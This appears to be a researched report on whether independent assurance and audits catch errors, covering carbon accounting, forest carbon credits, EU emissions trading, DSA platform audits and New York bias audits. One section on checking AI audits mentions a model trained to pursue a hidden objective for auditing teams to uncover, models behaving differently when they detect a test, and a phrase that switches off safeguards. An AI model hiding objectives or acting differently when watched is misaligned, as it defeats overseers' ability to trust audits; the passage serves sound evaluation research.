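*Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) builds a model that predicts a company's scope 1 and scope 2 emissions from its industry and level of production, then measures how far the reported figures are from the prediction. A smaller gap counts as better carbon accounting. The paper also uses two measures of quality based on survey data.

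If companies like our manufacturer usually emit about 110,000 tonnes, a report of 107,000 looks plausible and a report of 70,000 looks doubtful. Someone might have forgotten several factories, or the company might have unusually efficient ovens, in which case the model would penalise an accurate report. The measure is therefore better at showing average differences between groups of companies than at judging any one of them.

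*New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators' Attention* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that assurance narrowed the gap between reported and predicted emissions by 26 per cent for scope 1 and 34 per cent for scope 2. This gap is a proxy for accuracy, so the true errors could have fallen by more or less. Companies with more thorough assurance showed larger improvements. The emissions figures came from about 4,000 reports that 750 S&P 500 companies published between 2010 and 2020, and a check on data from 42 other countries gave similar results.

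The most persuasive finding is that reporting improved only for the emissions that the provider had checked. A company that buys assurance for its scope 1 emissions but not for scope 2 has the same managers and the same attitude to honesty for both. If the improvement arose only because careful companies both report better and buy assurance, the unchecked figures should have been better too. Gipper and colleagues also found no connection with the quality of companies' financial reporting, which is further evidence against that explanation.

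Some self-selection could remain even within one company. The manufacturer might pay for assurance of its gas emissions because it already has good gas meters, and leave out its electricity emissions because half the bills are missing. The assurance provider would then have contributed little to the difference in accuracy.

Gipper and colleagues conclude that assurance providers improve the figures by finding problems in companies' accounting systems. Companies with assurance left out fewer emissions and corrected more of their past errors. This fits the first example in this section, in which assured reports have fewer errors and more restatements.

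### Companies that report higher emissions

*On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting* (Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon, 2024) found another sign that companies without assurance may leave emissions out. Its sample was about 20,000 annual scope 1 figures from listed companies worldwide, covering 2016 to 2021. Companies with assurance reported 11.9 per cent more emissions than similar companies without it, and 7.9 per cent more relative to their size. These differences rose to 13.7 and 9.5 per cent when the analysis also allowed for whether a company had set an approved emissions target.

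Berg and colleagues suggest that companies without assurance may use more favourable assumptions or omit part of their emissions. If so, an investor who takes reported figures at face value will penalise the companies that count their emissions most carefully.

But a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The comparison controls for revenue, number of employees, market value, country and industry, but companies that match on all of these can still have different emissions. Two food manufacturers can have the same revenue and number of staff while one bakes bread in gas ovens and the other packs salads. The bakery emits more and is under more pressure to prove its figures, so it may be more likely to buy assurance. Some of the 11.9 per cent difference could therefore reflect higher emissions rather than more honest counting.

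If companies often leave emissions out, most restatements that correct environmental errors should raise the reported total, but Pinnuck and colleagues found no significant tendency in that direction. This may be because omissions are especially hard to discover. Someone checking a spreadsheet can find a wrong conversion factor in it, but not a factory that was left out, so many omissions may never lead to restatements.

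Berg and colleagues also found that companies with assurance later cut their emissions by about 7.5 per cent a year more than others, and their emissions relative to size by 3.3 per cent more. Approved targets no longer predicted lower emissions once the researchers controlled for assurance. They interpret assurance as a signal that a company is serious about cutting emissions. That signal may be useful to investors, but it suggests that companies with assurance were different to begin with, which makes it harder to attribute their higher figures to the assurance provider.

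### What happened when assurance became compulsory

A legal mandate covers companies that would not have chosen assurance, which removes much of the self-selection. Gipper and colleagues found that individual companies' carbon accounting improved after assurance became compulsory in Italy, France and Spain. Gelfand reports that the improvement was larger than under voluntary assurance.

A larger effect is plausible because companies with the worst data have the most to gain from assurance and are probably the least likely to volunteer for it. But Italy and Spain introduced their mandates at about the time that new EU rules on non-financial reporting took effect. Some of the improvement could have come from those rules, or from growing pressure from investors, rather than from assurance.

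Pinnuck and colleagues also found that the link between assurance and restatements depended on a country's laws, although they weren't studying assurance mandates. In countries that required companies or pension funds to report on social or environmental matters, the odds of a restatement were about eight times as high with assurance as without it. In other countries, assurance made practically no difference. The researchers had expected providers to be more careful where they had more reason to fear lawsuits. If that explains the result, a country that makes assurance compulsory but rarely holds providers responsible may see less benefit.

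The EU's reporting directive should eventually produce much better evidence. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026), from the body that drafts the EU's reporting standards, covers 905 assured statements for 2025, the second year of reporting under the directive. Many of these statements also give figures for 2024. Counting the 2024 figures that companies had to correct would show how often assurance providers missed errors in the first year. Researchers would have to separate errors from changes of method, which are likely to be common while companies are still learning the rules.

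For the first year, the main published evidence is the providers' own conclusions. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* mentions a very small number of qualified conclusions. This could mean most figures were right, companies corrected their errors when the provider found them, or limited assurance missed the errors. Readers can't tell from a clean report which of these happened. PwC sells assurance, so it benefits if readers believe the first explanation.

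The qualified conclusions are more informative about where problems arise. Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) lists providers' reasons for qualifying them, including inaccurate or missing scope 3 emissions, required measures that companies failed to report, and reliance on unverified third-party data. Providers also warned readers that they had not checked the previous year's figures.

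European countries adopted the directive unevenly, but a simple comparison between them would bring back the problem of self-selection. According to EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026), assurance was compulsory only in countries that had written the directive into national law, though many companies elsewhere published the same kind of statement anyway. These companies chose to report, and some also chose to buy assurance. Researchers would do better to follow the same companies before and after their country adopted the law.

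Assurance providers already have some of the best evidence on whether assurance makes reports more accurate, because during an engagement they list the errors they find and note which ones the client corrects before publication. If regulators collected these lists without the clients' names, researchers could count the errors that assurance prevented, which they can't do by studying published reports. The lists wouldn't include errors that providers missed, so someone would still need to recheck a random sample of the published figures.

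### Corrections, errors and trust

The best-supported finding is that companies with assurance publish more corrections. Three teams found this with different samples and methods, although the size of the effect is uncertain and nobody has shown that assurance caused all of it. The evidence that assurance leads to fewer errors is moderate for carbon emissions and weak for everything else. The carbon evidence depends heavily on Gipper and colleagues' comparison with predicted emissions, and no similar model can predict how many accidents a company should have had or how many of its suppliers should be paying fair wages.

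Assurance also seems to make readers more trusting, at least in experiments where they have to consider it. Outside the laboratory, Ryan Casey and Jonathan Grenier found in 2015 that American companies with assured sustainability reports had a lower cost of equity capital, which is the return that shareholders require. But well-run companies may find it easier both to attract investors and to pay for assurance, so this result has the same self-selection problem as the studies of errors.

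There is little sign that investors' trust depends on whether the figures turn out to be right. Michelon and colleagues compared companies' share prices over the three trading days around the publication of 484 reports, 92 of which contained a restatement. They found no significant difference between companies that had corrected old figures and those that hadn't. Investors may have seen the corrections as a sign of honesty, thought the amounts too small to affect profits, or not read them. In any of these cases, a company that corrects a wrong figure has little to fear from the stock market.

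## Verified claims tested against outside measurements

Carbon credits allow a more direct test of assurance than restatements do, because studies of restatements depend on companies to find and publish their own errors. A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it, and an outside firm has to verify the project's figures before the developer can sell any credits. Many of these projects protect forests that satellites photograph every year, so researchers can estimate what a project achieved without relying on its developer or its verifier. Their estimates are usually far lower than the verified figures.

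### How a carbon credit is made

Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. Verra, a non-profit based in Washington, runs the largest registry of voluntary credits. A forest project on its registry goes through five steps:

1. The developer picks one of the calculation methods that Verra has approved for this type of project.
2. It predicts how much forest people would clear without the project. This prediction is the baseline. Developers have usually taken it from past clearing in a "reference area", which they chose themselves within limits set by the method.
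3. It monitors the project and measures how much forest people actually clear.
4. An accredited outside firm, which the developer hires, verifies that the project followed the method and that the figures are right.
5. Verra reviews the firm's report and issues credits for the difference between the baseline and the measured loss, after deductions for risks such as clearing that has only moved elsewhere.

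Suppose a project protects 10 hectares of forest, and clearing one hectare releases 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer chooses a reference area near a road, where farmers cleared 5 per cent of the forest each year, so the baseline is a loss of 0.5 hectares a year. During the year, people clear only 0.1 hectares of the project's forest. Ignoring deductions, the method gives (0.5 − 0.1) × 250 = 100 tonnes. The verifier confirms that the reference area meets the method's rules, checks the satellite images and redoes the calculation. It correctly reports that the project has earned 100 credits.

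But the project is far from any road, and similar remote forests lost only 1.8 per cent of their trees that year. With a realistic baseline of 0.18 hectares, the project saved (0.18 − 0.1) × 250 = 20 tonnes. A company that buys all 100 credits to cancel 100 tonnes of its own emissions has cancelled only 20 tonnes.

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* defends verifiers by saying their job is to determine whether a project has credibly followed the rules, not to invent them. On that view, the verifier in the example did nothing wrong, even though the buyer has 80 credits that represent nothing.

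### Forest projects compared with similar forests

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) replaced developers' baselines with observations of other forests. For each project, it combined unprotected areas in the same country into a "synthetic control", chosen and weighted to have lost forest at about the same rate as the project site before the project began. The control's later losses were used to estimate what would have happened without the project. A developer's baseline normally stayed fixed for ten years, whereas a synthetic control reflects changes in the meantime, such as a new government policy against logging.

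*Science* published the final version of the study, covering 26 sites in six countries, in August 2023. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), 18 of the sites had enough public data to assess their credits. The developers' baselines would have justified about 89 million credits, but the researchers could link only 6.1 per cent of these to real emission reductions. Projects that had not significantly reduced deforestation accounted for 68 per cent of the credits.

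Verra rejected these results in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). It objected that each control consisted of one to nine circular areas, some hundreds of kilometres from the project. Projects near Colombia's Pacific coast, for example, had controls in the Amazon and the Andes. Verra also argued that the satellite data were unsuitable for this purpose, and that the researchers had examined only about a quarter of the forest projects on its registry.

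*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) repeated parts of the analysis and found that 24 of 30 sites failed stricter tests of whether the control had matched the project before the project started. Removing one step in selecting the controls reversed the result for seven sites. One project was in dense Congolese rainforest, but savanna dominated three of its four control areas.

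Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors. In one, West's team had used the 89 million credits that developers predicted instead of the 65 million that Verra issued. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, which still leaves more than nine in ten unsupported. Mitchard and colleagues argue that the poor data and controls hid further benefits, but they don't give their own overall estimate. Several of them worked for a forest-data company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. West had also worked in the industry, as a project developer and auditor.

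Later research supports part of the industry's case. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects, including West's. They found that 36 of the projects had slowed deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. But together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates justified (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). Nine very large projects account for much of the excess, and without them the ratio is about 4. Three projects had achieved more than they claimed.

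Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection that the satellite-based global forest maps researchers use may detect less clearing than developers' own maps, which could make a successful project look useless. In the 36 project areas where they could compare the two, the global map showed more clearing than the developers had reported, with a median of 0.26 per cent a year against 0.17. They couldn't make the same comparison for reference areas because developers' documents didn't include the necessary figures.

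The baselines are a better explanation. The reference areas mapped for 17 projects were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. They also lost forest about 1.7 times as fast as the researchers' controls, though with so few projects this difference could be due to chance. Developers' models then often predicted even more clearing. Swinfield and colleagues found that for most projects, another approved method, or different settings within one, would have given a more credible figure. Developers could choose the method and settings, and they earned more from a higher baseline.

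West co-authored the study, so it isn't a fully independent check on the earlier work. A different team, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), produced another of the six evaluations, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, which examined 52 projects in 12 countries. Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets* reports that 19 per cent of the projects met their stated targets.

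### Other kinds of carbon credit

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) assessed projects beyond tropical forests. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and applied the results to 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued worldwide. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real emission reductions.

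| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% | The same plants when they could not earn credits |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Similar unprotected forests |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | The same plants when they could not earn credits |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Published research on stove and fuel use |
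| Wind farms in China | 0% | Wind farms built without credits |
| Managing American forests to store more carbon | 0% | Similar forests outside the scheme |

In the two cases listed as zero, researchers found no statistically significant reduction, and Probst and colleagues counted that as no reduction, which may be slightly too harsh. Several members of the team also wrote studies included in the average.

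Credits from a real wind farm can still be worthless. If the company would have built the wind farm anyway, selling credits did not reduce emissions, even if a verifier visited the turbines and the electricity meters were accurate.

One of the cookstove studies was a randomised trial, which avoids arguments about whether the comparison group was suitable. Researchers in India gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Among the households with new stoves, 40 per cent kept using the old one as well. The trial covered a single small project, but that project's credits had also depended on the assumption that a new stove saves fuel.

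Independent estimates can disagree about individual projects. Two research teams assessed the same 26 forest projects, and one concluded that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real while the other concluded that 18.5 per cent were. Both figures are low, but the correlation between the teams' estimates for individual projects was only 0.4. The evidence that forest credits as a group were inflated is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which projects inflated them.

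### Errors that verifiers missed

In some cases, projects had broken the existing rules and the verifiers hadn't noticed. In 2024 Verra rejected 37 projects in China that were supposed to cut methane by changing how farmers watered their rice. Its review, which drew partly on satellite data, found that developers had overstated the area of the fields and lacked evidence that the changes had taken place. Four outside firms had audited these projects, and 25 of them had already received 4.56 million credits. Verra suspended all four firms from auditing agriculture and forestry projects in March 2025 (Verra, 2025).

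The cookstove company C-Quest Capital reported its own misconduct to the American authorities. According to *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the company's former chief operating officer pleaded guilty in 2024. Prosecutors also charged its former chief executive and another manager, who are presumed innocent. Prosecutors allege that managers altered survey results, and that staff repaired or rebuilt broken and missing stoves in the survey samples and then reported them as working. If so, a verifier who inspected those stoves afterwards would have found nothing wrong with them.

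Verra recalculated the reductions for 22 of the company's projects and cancelled 5.0 million credits, almost a third of the 15.8 million those projects had received. The recalculation corrected the figures under Verra's method but didn't establish how much carbon dioxide the stoves had kept out of the air. The research on other cookstove projects suggests that the remaining credits could also overstate the reductions.

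The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had identified as significantly overstating their benefits, as Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes. Verra replied that these were less than 4 per cent of its projects, that some involved alleged fraud by developers, and that four firms had carried out most of the faulty validations. The first point is fair, because a sample of projects chosen for their known problems can't show how often verifiers fail. But Verra's figure isn't an error rate either, since nobody has independently measured the rest of its projects.

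### Bad verification, bad rules and uncertain measurements

A verified figure can differ from an outside estimate for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In the first example, the verifier correctly confirmed 100 tonnes and the method was at fault. Suppose instead that people had cleared 0.3 hectares of the project and the verifier had overlooked it. Even with the generous baseline, the right answer would have been (0.5 − 0.3) × 250 = 50 tonnes, so the verifier would have made an error. Better training, surprise visits or a suspension might prevent another such error, but they wouldn't fix a bad baseline.

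Or suppose that comparable forests had lost anything from 1 to 5 per cent of their trees, and nobody knew which was most like the project. The true saving could then be anywhere from 0 to 100 tonnes, and an outside estimate of 20 tonnes wouldn't prove that either the verifier or the method was wrong. To allow for this uncertainty, a registry could issue fewer credits than the central estimate, or a buyer could spread its purchases over many projects so that the errors partly cancel out.

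Real cases are not always easy to separate. Giles told Mongabay that one audit had required more than 100 judgments (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). If the method lets a developer choose among several reference areas, a sceptical verifier could object when the developer picks the one that makes the project look best. But the verifier has little reason to object, because the developer pays it and a recognised body has approved the method.

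Verra has since changed its rules for forest projects. In the new method, independent data providers calculate the baseline from deforestation across a whole region, so developers no longer choose the reference area. Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but warn that the method still relies on predictions. They want registries to issue credits only after comparing a project with similar forests over the same period.

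### Emissions trading

Verifiers have an easier task in the EU's emissions trading system, where a factory or power station must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The operator measures its fuel and materials and applies emission factors, following a monitoring plan the authorities have approved. An accredited verifier then gives reasonable assurance on the annual total. According to *Verifiers* (2024), a guide from the German emissions trading authority DEHSt, the verifier checks the data, inspects the installation and compares what it finds with the approved plan.

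This is still a check against a method. The rules on EUR-Lex (2025) exclude permitted measurement uncertainty from the definition of a misstatement. If a plant reports 100,000 tonnes and its meters are allowed to be wrong by 2 per cent, the report wouldn't count as misstated if the true figure were 101,500 tonnes. But the method's result can't be far from the true figure, because the plant actually burned the gas, and a cubic metre of gas contains a known amount of carbon. No meter can check a forest baseline, because it describes clearing that never happened.

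The incentives also differ. A plant saves money by under-reporting its emissions, but the authorities then lose revenue, so they have a reason to look for unreported tonnes. For voluntary credits, Giles argues that the developer, auditor, registry and buyer all benefit from a higher number.

There seems to be no published estimate of how often verified emissions from power stations are materially wrong, though it is reasonable to expect them to be much more accurate than forest credits. Industry Decarbonization's *Errors and Inconsistencies in European Emission Data* points out that many of the same plants also appear in a separate EU pollution database, which allows a comparison. The two databases treat emissions from burning wood and other biomass differently, so a mismatch may not be an error. Matching figures would also be weak evidence of accuracy, since the operator supplies both and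 could leave the same boiler out of each. A stronger test would be for inspectors to remeasure a random sample of plants, as the back-checks in Gujarat did.

### Independent checks on AI audits

Nobody yet knows how often AI audits reach the wrong conclusion. Helpful evidence could come from incident records, repeat tests by a second evaluator, deliberately planted faults, and later discoveries about models that passed.

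Incident records show what happened in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test that could change a model's behavior. Suppose an auditor concludes that a bank's chatbot reveals a customer's details in no more than one conversation in a million, and the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. There should then be at most about 10 leaks a month. Thirty confirmed leaks in a month would be strong evidence that the auditor was wrong, unless the bank had changed the chatbot since the audit. Two reported leaks would be much weaker evidence that the auditor was right, because most victims may never find out that their details were revealed.

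For catastrophic risks, incident records may provide almost no evidence until a disaster has happened. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, an auditor who wrongly called it safe would still have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in ten years. Records of near misses would be more useful. From 2028, Illinois will receive both audit reports and safety incident reports from the largest developers, so its officials could compare them. But an incident wouldn't necessarily mean that the audit was wrong, because a developer can faithfully follow a weak safety framework, just as the forest project followed its method.

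A second evaluator can check the first one's work by repeating the same tests on the same version of the model, which should reveal invented results, faulty grading and mistakes in the analysis. It should also get access through an ordinary customer account, in case the developer gave the first evaluator a safer version, much like the repaired stoves. But two evaluators who use the same tests will miss the same problems, just as a second verifier of the forest project would have confirmed 100 tonnes.

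It is more informative to let the second evaluator design its own search. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, of which 10 are the same. The second evaluator's search turned up 10 of the first one's 20 flaws, or half. If it finds half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the two evaluators found 25 flaws, so about five remain, and the first evaluator missed about a third of the total. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both evaluators will tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Disagreement between evaluators can also be hard to interpret, as it was for the two teams that assessed the same forest projects.

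**Planted faults** avoid this difficulty because whoever plants them knows the right answer. A regulator could have someone train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to an auditor along with several normal models, and see whether the auditor finds the problem. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who hadn't been told what it was. Three teams identified the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. One model and four teams are too few to establish a general success rate, but the result suggests that an auditor's access matters.

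Measuring an auditor's success rate would take many more trials. If an auditor finds 14 of 20 planted faults, its observed rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The test also needs normal models, with no planted fault, because an auditor that reports a hidden flaw in every model would find all 20.

The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble natural ones. Researchers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and an artificial flaw may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident in training. An auditor who suspects a test may also work harder than usual. Forest researchers face a similar limit when they test statistical methods on simulated landscapes with known rates of deforestation. These simulations can probably rule out bad methods, but a method that passes may still perform poorly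 on a real forest.

Researchers may later discover flaws that nobody thought to plant. Suppose an auditor clears a model in 2028, and in 2030 a researcher finds a phrase that switches off its safeguards. If the phrase doesn't work on a stored copy of the 2028 version, a later update probably introduced the flaw. If it does, the flaw was there during the audit and the auditor's conclusion was wrong. The auditor wasn't necessarily careless, though, because the methods available in 2028 may not have been able to find the flaw.

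Counts of such discoveries have the same ambiguity as restatements, because a model that hundreds of researchers examine will appear to have more missed flaws than one that nobody examines. A regulator could reduce this bias by choosing old models at random and paying for the same amount of new testing on each. Developers would have to keep the old versions in working order. The records that California's auditors must keep would be of limited use for retesting if the developer had deleted the model.

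## What the first mandatory audits of algorithms found

Two laws have produced a small public record of algorithm audits. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to hire an outside auditor every year, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools. Lawmakers adopted both before the release of ChatGPT, but the auditors faced two problems that auditors of frontier models will also face. The legal duties were vague, and only the client fully understood the systems being audited.

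### How the EU's platform audits work

The DSA's audit requirement covers online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), or at least 45 million users. The European Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, bringing the total to 28 services (Xinhua, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements*, 2026). The three have until the end of December to meet the extra obligations (The Brussels Times, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*, 2026), so an audit report on ChatGPT is unlikely before late 2027. The auditor will examine ChatGPT as a search engine, for risks such as illegal content and harm to children, not for the catastrophic risks in the Illinois Act.

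The auditor checks dozens of obligations, from simple ones, such as giving users a point of contact, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The Commission's detailed rules require auditors to provide reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, and to analyse inherent, control and detection risk.

For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report and either follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

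The platform chooses and pays the auditor. A firm can't take the job if it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and it must not sell any in the following year. It can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row. The Act creates no register or licence for these auditors.

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist company, audited Wikipedia. Accounting firms therefore had about 90 per cent of this market from the start, compared with 59 per cent of sustainability assurance.

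### Mostly negative opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how readers see the results.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments, or no overall opinion | 3 | 3 |
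| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, only the pornography site Stripchat got a positive overall opinion, and only Snapchat got one that was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Two other services that had to be audited, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

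Most platforms failed overall even though they passed most of their obligations, because one negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform has 60 obligations and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all is 0.94⁶⁰, or about 2 per cent. A platform that files one form late can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that fails half its obligations.

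The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. The three percentages for single obligations add up to 100, so they evidently leave out obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds a conclusion that would have been negative, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four new services, so the two percentages cover different sets of services.

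Comparisons between platforms have problems too. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025. Its auditor and Stripchat's gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every obligation in the article, so a single failing could count several times. The best and worst results of 2025 were both counted this way.

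Auditors failed platforms most often on duties whose results they could check. When someone reports illegal content, for example, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43 per cent of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15 per cent. On the much harder duty to identify and assess systemic risks, only 5 per cent were negative, while 45 per cent were positive with comments and 18 per cent of auditors reached no conclusion. Auditors probably find it easier to fail a platform for a late notice than for a poor risk assessment, though platforms may instead be better at assessing risks than at sending notices on time.

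A full count of the third round's opinions isn't possible yet, because the round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covered the first documents. In one of the new reports, FTI again rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning, and Pornhub hasn't changed its policy after two negative conclusions.

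### Criteria that platforms defined

Much of the DSA uses words such as "promptly" and "frequently", which an auditor has to interpret before checking whether a platform complies. Holznagel read most of the first audit reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and found that auditors avoided interpreting such words. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of each obligation verbatim as its criterion and added Meta's own definition if Meta had one. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

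Facebook defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It must also suspend frequent offenders, which it defined as users who had broken the rules seven times in a year, and it blocked them for 24 hours. Holznagel considers the second definition surprisingly generous to offenders. An auditor who accepts it can carefully check whether Facebook blocks people after seven violations and still not know whether Facebook complies with the law.

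The auditors could reply that the Commission's rules tell them to define criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks. Holznagel accepts that the rules are ambiguous, but argues that platforms should only supply measurements, not interpret the law. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk to broad obligations open to subjective interpretation, and says more guidance is needed. Both explanations are reasonable. An accounting firm has no special authority to decide what the law means, but if it adopts the client's definition, it is no longer checking compliance with the law.

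The criteria for protecting children have since become more specific. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines for platforms, in which it said that asking users to state their age isn't enough. Scott and Jahangir report that most platforms compared themselves with these guidelines in 2026. The guidelines aren't binding. In Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, KPMG staff suggest that platforms could either follow them or explain why not, but leave open how far the third round of audits will apply them. Auditors still now have a benchmark that the client didn't write, though the Commission took almost three years after the Act's adoption to provide it, and it covers only this obligation.

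### Audits without assurance of the algorithms

Recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees, are among the main reasons for the DSA's rules on systemic risk. In 2025 no platform got a negative conclusion on the two articles specifically about these systems. The year before, 13 to 25 per cent of conclusions on the various obligations were negative. The two articles mostly require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and to offer an option that doesn't use profiling, so a platform can meet these requirements and still recommend harmful videos to teenagers.

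An auditor could examine such effects in the risk assessment, but in its first report on YouTube, EY gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms have inherent limitations and may not consistently work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel replies that a suspicion that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to test it.

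The firms did examine some technical material. EY inspected documentation and code to confirm that the factors YouTube disclosed to users matched those in its system. For the risk assessment, EY inspected how YouTube had scored each risk but apparently didn't make its own estimates. This is like checking that the food manufacturer has a procedure for finding missing factories without looking for any.

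Auditors seem to have done little testing as ordinary users. EY reported, for example, that it had inspected a submission to Facebook and seen the automatic confirmation. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send large numbers of reports and time the responses. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option without profiling didn't stay on after a user chose it, but EY didn't mention the problem. FTI was somewhat more ambitious with X. It ran readability tests on the terms of service, which must be in plain language, and stated the benchmark it used.

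The requirement for reasonable assurance didn't prevent any of this. If auditors interpret the obligation as a duty to have a procedure, a high level of assurance adds little, because they only have to do enough work to support a conclusion on that narrow criterion.

### Withheld opinions and a replaced auditor

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating them. The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends this in many cases. The firms say the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects they also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

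Holznagel finds no exemption for such cases in the Act, and EY itself confirmed that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor rarely has all the evidence a regulator might hold, so it could use this reasoning to avoid almost any difficult conclusion. The reasoning also leaves the audit incomplete where the regulator already suspects a problem.

FTI didn't follow the group's advice when it audited X. It gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks, although the Commission had been investigating both since December 2023. Among other failings, X couldn't produce the assessment it said it had made of the risks from its use of data. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these obligations because the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI.

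X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation. BDO's conclusions on the other individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments. Only one other platform of the original 19, AliExpress, changed auditors for the second round. The effect was the same as if X had wanted a more lenient firm, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. A company may have good reasons to change its auditor, and some audit laws require it to do so periodically.

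BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason. Because the two auditors treated similar facts differently, readers who compare only the overall results could easily conclude that X had done worse.

When the Commission finishes an investigation, its decision could be used to check the auditor's work. It has fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. But KPMG had given no conclusion in the first round of audits on how AliExpress managed its systemic risks, so we can't tell from the fine whether KPMG would have found the problem.

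### What New York's bias audits calculate

Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies to employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

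impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Say a tool screens 1,000 applicants and selects some of them for interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 138 | 27.6% | 0.92 |
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.80 |
| White applicants | 800 | 240 | 30% | 1.00 |
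| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Black men, white women and white men | 900 | 270 | 30% | 1.00 |

The separate figures for sex and race look acceptable under a common American rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The combined groups matter because the tool still selects Black women at only 60 per cent of the rate for everyone else. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

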